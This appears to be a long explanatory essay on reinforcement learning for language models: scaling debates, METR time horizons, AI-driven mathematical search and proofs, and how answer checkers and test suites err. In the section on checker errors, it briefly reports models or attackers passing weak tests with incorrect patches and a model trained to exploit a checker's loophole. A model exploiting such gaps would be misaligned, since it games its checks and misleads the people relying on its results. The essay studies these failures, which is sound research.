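GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit or blame. So does ScaleRL, a more recent training method described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If one step in 100 is a mistake, both methods separate it from the 99 sound steps only by averaging over many attempts.

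This averaging is slow when a step makes only a small difference. Suppose the agent reads a log file before editing the code in half of its attempts. If reading it raises the pass rate from 45% to 55%, distinguishing the effect from chance (at two standard errors) takes about 400 attempts. If the pass rate rises only from 49.5% to 50.5%, it takes about 40,000. An effect one tenth the size needs 100 times as many attempts. The same attempts also provide evidence about all the other choices, so the number needed doesn't multiply with every step. But long tasks tend to contain many choices that each matter a little.

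PPO's value model can help because it estimates the chance of success at each point in the attempt. If the estimate drops from 60% to 20% just after the agent deletes a configuration file, most of the penalty falls on the deletion. But the value model learns from the same verdicts, so its estimates may be poor on tasks the policy has rarely completed. Process rewards address the problem directly when a checker can judge individual steps. Partial credit at the end also adds some information. A 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

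### More training or longer reasoning

Ord's second argument uses benchmark scores instead of information theory. A developer can use extra computing power for reinforcement learning or for *inference* (running the finished model), where it lets the model write more reasoning before it answers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning needs a 10,000-fold increase in computing power to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference.

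The main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME scores against computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the power by the same amount. Using 100 times more computing power for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in computing power.

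OpenAI's next model, o3, followed a similar trend. Over a 10,000-fold increase in training that began with o1, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Taken literally, the two training curves imply that going from 20% to 80% would need increases of about 4,300-fold and 7,400-fold, so 10,000-fold is a generous rounding for that gain. As a further check, Ord notes that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens after roughly ten times as much training. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, but Ord had to assume that training had increased another tenfold.

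The estimate therefore depends on a few points from one company's graphs, mostly for one mathematics competition. It also depends on scores continuing to rise in a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Ord thinks the line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, which would flatten later.

Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump between generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training than the last. Earlier research suggested that 100 times more training helped about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the number of factors of ten again, from three to six, gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This estimate combines two rough exchange rates, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

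The early gains added little to the total cost of training because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once the two costs are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In the first version of the argument, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. In the November revision, Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase before cheap scaling ended.

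### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this, including that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve performance on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. Users pay for that reasoning every time they run the model.

Its first objection is that these costs fall quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5-fold to 10-fold each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate how capable small, cheap models are. At the faster rate, a job that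 costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. This objection is about the cost of using a model, so it doesn't rebut Ord's claim that extra training brings poor returns.

Epoch AI argues that the graphs contain too few points to support strong conclusions and have no numbers on the axis for computing power. Ord's revised paper includes a version with relative numbers on that axis, which resolves the problem of scale but adds no data. Epoch AI also points out that better algorithms can make the training curve steeper, and that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI's curve became twice as steep, matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference computing would take a 100-fold increase in training computing instead of a 10,000-fold one. The ScaleRL runs were far smaller than OpenAI's, so it is unknown whether the improvement would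 hold at that size.

### Curves fitted to training runs

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance rises with training. They fitted the pass rate R on unseen mathematics problems to the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. With B = 2, a run has made 1% of its gain at one tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

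The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the run followed the prediction up to 100,000. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling of the training methods they compared. If the fit is right, more computing power would never take that model much past 61%.

Other changes can raise the ceiling, however. In an earlier version of the method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Raising the limit on an attempt from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed learning at first, as expected from the information argument, but in this case it raised the ceiling enough to be worthwhile.

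Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to their training runs. Both fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, because the plateau appears only late in training. Extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing power used for the fit, and those in coding and planning were noisier. A good fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in computing power.

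Research on agents has produced other curves. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and fitted

L = 0.85 × N^−0.30 + 0.10

where L is a loss (lower is better) and N is the number of parameters. On this curve, a model ten times larger has half as much loss above the floor of 0.10. Within that range, more varied training data helped more than a larger model. The paper doesn't test whether the curve holds for models above 32 billion parameters, which would include the leading ones.

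Reinforcement learning may scale less regularly than pre-training, partly because the data change as the policy improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted accurate curves to results from agents playing Craftax, a survival game, but no single straight line on a logarithmic scale described the best result for each amount of computing power throughout training.

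### METR's time horizons

If long tasks take so many resources to learn, we might expect progress on them to slow down. The best-known measure of that progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fit a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

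Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's January 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. On a new set of harder tasks, the best public models had horizons of 27 hours.

These results show that thin feedback has not stopped progress on long tasks, contrary to the simplest pessimistic prediction. They don't show that reinforcement learning now takes little time or compute, because a horizon measures what the finished model can do, however it was produced. Better pre-training, better algorithms and longer reasoning all raise it. A model can also practise on short tasks and carry the skill over to longer ones. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete,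 so an attempt at a 27-hour task need not take 27 hours.

Some of the recent speed-up probably comes from AI systems helping with AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

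An earlier period fits Ord's argument better. Ryan Greenblatt had thought large increases in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he reported that the doubling time for horizons had shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, without a very large jump. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test them on long tasks with the same token limit. OpenAI's graphs come closest to this, but they cover competition mathematics.

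The trend is more certain than the horizons. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

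A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The latest models are well past that easier range, so it can't explain their recent progress.

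A model is also far from dependably automating tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. GRPO could have learned only from the tasks with mixed results.

The largest limitation is that METR's main set consists mostly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, much like the tasks used in training. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the overall quality of their work. The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains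 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even there, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Horizons on companies' own work seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons at 80% reliability, estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from errors in the estimates, since METR had not measured those horizons directly.

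## Searching for one checked solution to an open problem

Someone with an open problem in mathematics needs only one solution, and once a checker has accepted it, nobody needs the model to find it again. Jason Wei calls this "train=test" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The model trains on the only problem it has to solve, so overfitting to that problem does no harm. Overfitting is normally a fault because a model has to work on new problems. A company that trains a model to fix bugs, for example, wants it to fix bugs it has never seen.

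The model's reliability also matters much less. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 30,000, and the checker picks out the attempt that worked. But the checker has to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly accepted one bad attempt in 10,000, the same search would produce about three false solutions alongside the expected three real ones.

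A system can keep the model's weights fixed and use the checker's scores to choose which earlier attempts to include in the next prompt, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does. Or it can use the scores to update the weights, as RLVR does, so that the model gets better at the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a newer system, TTT-Discover, combine search with weight updates.

### AlphaEvolve: search with a fixed model

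Wei's example of a problem for AlphaEvolve is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A candidate answer is a list of 33 numbers, giving two coordinates and an angle for each small hexagon. A short program can check that no two small hexagons overlap and calculate the side length of the outer hexagon needed to enclose them. A shorter side gets a better score, so even an inefficient packing gives the search a score to improve on.

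Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the search as a loop. Applied to the hexagons, it would run as follows.

1. A person writes the scoring function and a crude starting program, which might just set the hexagons out in rows, and marks the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve may rewrite.
2. The software draws one program from a database to serve as the parent, along with several others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
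3. A language model proposes changes to the parent program.
4. The software runs the changed program and scores the packing it produces.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

Selection happens in the database, which keeps a varied set of programs and reuses high-scoring ones as parents. The variety keeps the search from getting stuck making small changes to one idea.

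The candidates are programs rather than packings, and for many problems each program is a search method that starts from the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One proposal from the language model can therefore start a long search by ordinary computation. Novikov and colleagues found that the final constructions often came from a sequence of programs, in which early ones made large gains from a random start and later ones made fine adjustments.

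AlphaEvolve found a new packing for the 11 hexagons, as R&D World reported. The score shows that a packing is valid and beats the previous record, but not that it is the smallest possible. If the inner hexagons have sides of length 1, comparing areas gives a lower limit of √11, or about 3.32, for the side of the outer hexagon. Hexagons set at different angles leave gaps, though, so the true minimum may be well above that.

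Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Novikov and colleagues started that search from a simple program, but for some other matrix sizes they got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

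The language models, two versions of Gemini 2.0, did not learn from any of this. A later session on the same problem would reuse the database but start with the same models. AlphaEvolve's results therefore suggest that automatic scoring is useful, but they are not evidence about trial-and-error training. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, also with fixed models, that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

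### AlphaProof: training on variants of the target

AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, which serves as both the environment and the proof checker. A person or a program first writes the theorem as a formal statement. The policy then proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns whatever remains to be proved. For example, if the statement is that n² + n is even for every whole number n, one step might split it into two cases, n even and n odd, and the attempt succeeds once both are proved.

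*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, AlphaProof practised on problems that software had translated into Lean, about 80 million of them according to Nature Asia (2025). A mistranslated problem does little harm, because Lean still correctly checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement as written.

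The second stage is for the hardest problems, where successes may be too rare to learn from. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the target theorem and updates its weights by training on them as a curriculum for that one problem. For a theorem about all whole numbers, variants might cover only small numbers, add a helpful assumption or weaken the conclusion.

AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a performance Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. People already knew the solutions to those problems, so the result shows that the method works on hard problems but not that it can solve open ones.

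### TTT-Discover: training on the target itself

TTT-Discover trains a model directly on the open problem rather than on variants. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used it to train an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for 50 updates of 512 attempts each. The full run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem.

They changed the training objective because ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, whereas a discovery depends on the best attempt. For attempts that begin from the same earlier solution, TTT-Discover maximises

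J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose one policy always scores 0.8, while another scores 0.5 nine times in ten and 1.0 the rest of the time. The first has the better average, 0.8 against 0.55. With β = 20, J is 16 for the first policy and 17.7 for the second, so training prefers the one that occasionally does something exceptional. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one gives too little credit to the tiny improvements that come later, so the system adjusts β as it goes.

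Like AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover keeps a store of earlier solutions and usually starts from one of them. It favours solutions that have led to a very good one, and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

One of the test problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce no difference more than once. As n grows, the lowest achievable count divided by n approaches a constant that nobody knows exactly. A good construction proves an upper bound on that constant.

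The table compares TTT-Discover with the same model making the same number of attempts without learning. The autocorrelation inequalities are two related problems about constants. The last row gives times, in microseconds, from a competition to write fast code for the Nvidia H100, a graphics processor.

| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | Fixed model, 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
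| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| H100 code (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover beat the fixed model on all four tasks and set records on three. On minimum overlap, however, simply sampling 25,600 attempts beat AlphaEvolve, so part of the progress came from a capable model and many attempts. In a second programming competition, TTT-Discover's code was no faster than the best human entry.

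The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the fixed model started every attempt from scratch while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, is a fairer comparison because it reuses earlier solutions without changing the model's weights. With the same model and number of attempts, it did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematical problems. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that OpenEvolve's long prompts caused many attempts to end before the model had finished. Learning on the problem probably helps, but it's unclear how much.

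### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that follows these equations can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Proving this is one of the official ways to settle the problem.

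According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Each flow in the sequence needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. The remaining step was to keep it smooth, as the prize problem requires.

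Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach with language models about a year before the announcement. By August 22 they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing a rumour about their work.

OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. They also set easier problems, including blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex, a coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the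 effort began. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 300 times as many as a typical TTT-Discover run. At $15 per million, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $2 million. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI says the agents improved through messages, shared results and new prompts. The model was still in general training, and the researchers switched to a newer version partway through the search, but their account mentions no training on the Navier–Stokes problem itself. Lean was used only after the agents had found the argument. It established that the proof was correct, but OpenAI does not describe it as a source of rewards during the search.

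Credit for the work is in dispute. Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before it was public, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a further proof, made with extensive help from AI, that blowup can happen with no outside force. It also has a version that a computer can check. Terence Tao described the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

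### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23 and 24, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two similar-looking quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have many more terms for larger matrices. A computer can still calculate the determinant quickly because its minus signs allow a shortcut, but nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent.

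VP contains families of polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a number of additions and multiplications bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof puts the number of operations needed for the permanent of an n × n matrix at no less than

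2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

where Ω means "at least a constant times". A fixed power nᶜ equals 2^(c log n) with logarithms to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows c log n whatever the value of c, the permanent eventually needs more operations than any fixed power of n allows.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's proof followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) notes that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

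Some of the ideas came from people. Computational Complexity traces Anthropic's argument to a variant of Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum" and to diagonalisation, an old technique for proving that one class of problems is larger than another. These are general tools, whereas Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had a plan for the specific problem and had carried out much of it. People have also begun to study the new arguments. Within a week, Lowengrub (2026) had published an explanation, *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, that reduces the result to a simple theorem about networks, although proving that theorem requires advanced geometry.

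### Linear programming

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. A factory might use it to choose how much of each product to make from limited materials. An algorithm for it is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the input numbers have. Whether such an algorithm existed was an open problem for decades, and OpenAI released one on November 24.

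The same batch of papers disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints of a linear program describe a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, according to the conjecture, the shortest route along edges between any two corners is at most some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed shapes that break every such limit. A method that only moves along edges will therefore sometimes take a very long time, so the new algorithm must do something else.

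Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that computers have checked the proofs, but that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the instructions or how much its researchers steered the work. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the method came from people.

The algorithm needed a proof because being strongly polynomial is a claim about every possible input, and running it on a million examples could show only that it is fast on those examples. Once proved, the algorithm can be used on any linear program, even if the model that found it never solves another problem.

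### What the successes leave out

It is hard to estimate the success rate from the number of solved problems alone. In August, OpenAI released proofs for ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. By contrast, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they tried.

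Some announced results also lack an exact check. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 188 of the papers in OpenAI's public collection as of early October. OpenAI warns there that only some have Lean versions and that some of the others "could have issues".

Reinforcement learning against automatic checks may have produced much of the skill of the models behind these results, but the companies' accounts don't separate its effect from those of pre-training, human guidance or the number of agents. TTT-Discover is better evidence that training on a single open problem can work, though its successes are improved constructions and faster code, which fall far short of solving a Millennium problem.

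### Where the search runs out

In the search for elliptic curves of high rank, a system can keep setting records without answering the main question. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Standard rules for combining solutions produce infinitely many others from that one, with fractional values. The *rank* is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. This curve has rank 1. Given a curve and 32 proposed solutions, a computer can check whether the solutions are valid and independent.

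Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of a curve from at least 29 to at least 32, Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow without limit. Finding a curve of rank 33 would break the record but wouldn't answer that question, because a proof that ranks are bounded must cover every curve, and a proof that they are unbounded must show that there are curves above any given rank.

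A different difficulty is that many problems offer no partial score. Lean rejects a long proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. TTT-Discover's objective doesn't help here, because an attempt earns credit in proportion to

e^(βR) / E[e^(βR)] − 1

If every attempt scores 0, the learning signal for each is 1/1 − 1 = 0 (leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model), and the policy learns nothing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose only problems with continuous scores.

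Sometimes a person can design a finer score. In the matrix search, the number of multiplications changes only in whole steps, so Novikov and colleagues also measured how often a program reached its best number from different random starting points. They rated a program higher if it found a 49-multiplication method more often, even if it had not yet found one with 48. For a proof, the usual approach is to work on an easier related problem. AlphaProof generates these problems itself, while OpenAI's researchers chose the Euler equations.

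Someone also has to choose the problem and state it in a form a program can check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides AlphaEvolve's scoring function. Writing a good one can take much longer than running the search. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's use by experts, the participants worked for many months to find which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what was missing from their problem description only by looking at early results. For a theorem, someone has to make sure the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

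## How checkers err, and which errors stop learning

A checker can accept a wrong attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right attempts it rejects. These rates alone don't determine the effect of training. One model learned competition mathematics from a checker that reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, but another lost nearly all its ability to do sums because its checker accepted any answer containing the word "python".

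### Answer checkers mostly reject right answers

An answer checker has to recognise the right answer in whatever form the model writes it. "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares characters treats them as different. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested checkers that follow fixed rules on answers from a strong open model. When these checkers accepted a mathematics answer, it was right at least 99% of the time. But on average they accepted only 86% to 93% of right answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors. That share fell to 78% on one hard set of problems and to between 35% and 58% on general science questions. It also fell as models got better, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

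*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation, especially where the response or the answer key contained ordinary words. Having a small language model recheck each rejected response raised final scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer.

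A checker's errors depend heavily on how the developer sets it up. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. Given the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the answer key, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, which is what a tolerance of 0.01% would produce.

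The answer key itself can be wrong. For another experiment in the survey, researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were right, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

### Tests mostly accept wrong programs

A test suite errs in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because it tries them on only a few inputs. HumanEval is a standard set of short programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts each model got. On MBPP, a similar set of basic Python problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of the disputed programs were wrong, so longer suites have faults too.

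Tests for real software have larger gaps. In a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of tasks, and it needed only one try on 18.4% of them. These figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a gap. Ordinary training doesn't include such a search, so it will reinforce exploiting a gap only if some of the policy's attempts happen to do so.

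Adding tests can reverse the problem. In the same study, replacement tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. (Language models used as judges tend to accept too much, though not always.)

### How random errors shrink the signal

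Suppose the checker errs at random. It accepts each wrong attempt with probability a and rejects each right attempt with probability b, whatever the attempt contains. A right attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. Training learns from the difference:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdict has nothing to do with correctness.

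If a checker has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, right attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, a difference of J = 0.7. In a group of 8 with 2 right attempts, the expected mean reward is (2 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.375. Right attempts average 0.525 above that mean and wrong ones 0.175 below it. With a perfect checker these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors reduce both to 70% of their full size. False positives give every attempt some unearned reward, but they also raise the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it.

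GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which the errors also change. In a large group with the same proportions, they raise it from 0.433 to 0.484, and the advantage of a right attempt falls from 1.73 to 1.08, about 63% of its value without the errors.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for the whole course of training. In its simplest version, if w is the probability of a wrong attempt at some task,

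dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong attempts die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong attempts more readily than right ones, and training removes the right ones.

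As long as J is positive, a smaller J only slows training. Ignoring the change in σ, training takes about 1/J times as many updates as at J = 1, or 1.4 times as many at J = 0.7 and twice as many at J = 0.5.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and reversing the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

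| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted order and the predicted reversal below zero. At J = 0.7 the model made 5.8 points of progress, compared with 8.0 with a perfect checker. The theory's more surprising prediction is that the noisy runs eventually catch up, but these runs were too short to test it. The theory predicts this only without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves it making more wrong attempts at that point.

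A difference in σ can explain why the two runs at J = 0.3 differ. On a task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a checker that accepts 70% of wrong attempts gives widely spread rewards, while one that rejects 70% of right attempts gives almost all zeros. σ is more than twice as large with the first checker, so learning starts out less than half as fast. At the same J, false positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives do while the model still fails most tasks. This explanation assumes large groups, and the theory predicts the opposite order late in training, when most attempts are right.

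In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was right. When they reversed 50%, which makes J zero, the model didn't learn.

That is a smaller loss than J = 0.2 would suggest, and another experiment in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* helps explain why. Rewarding the model for using typical reasoning phrases, without checking its answer, also took it past 70%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from drawing out an ability the model already had.

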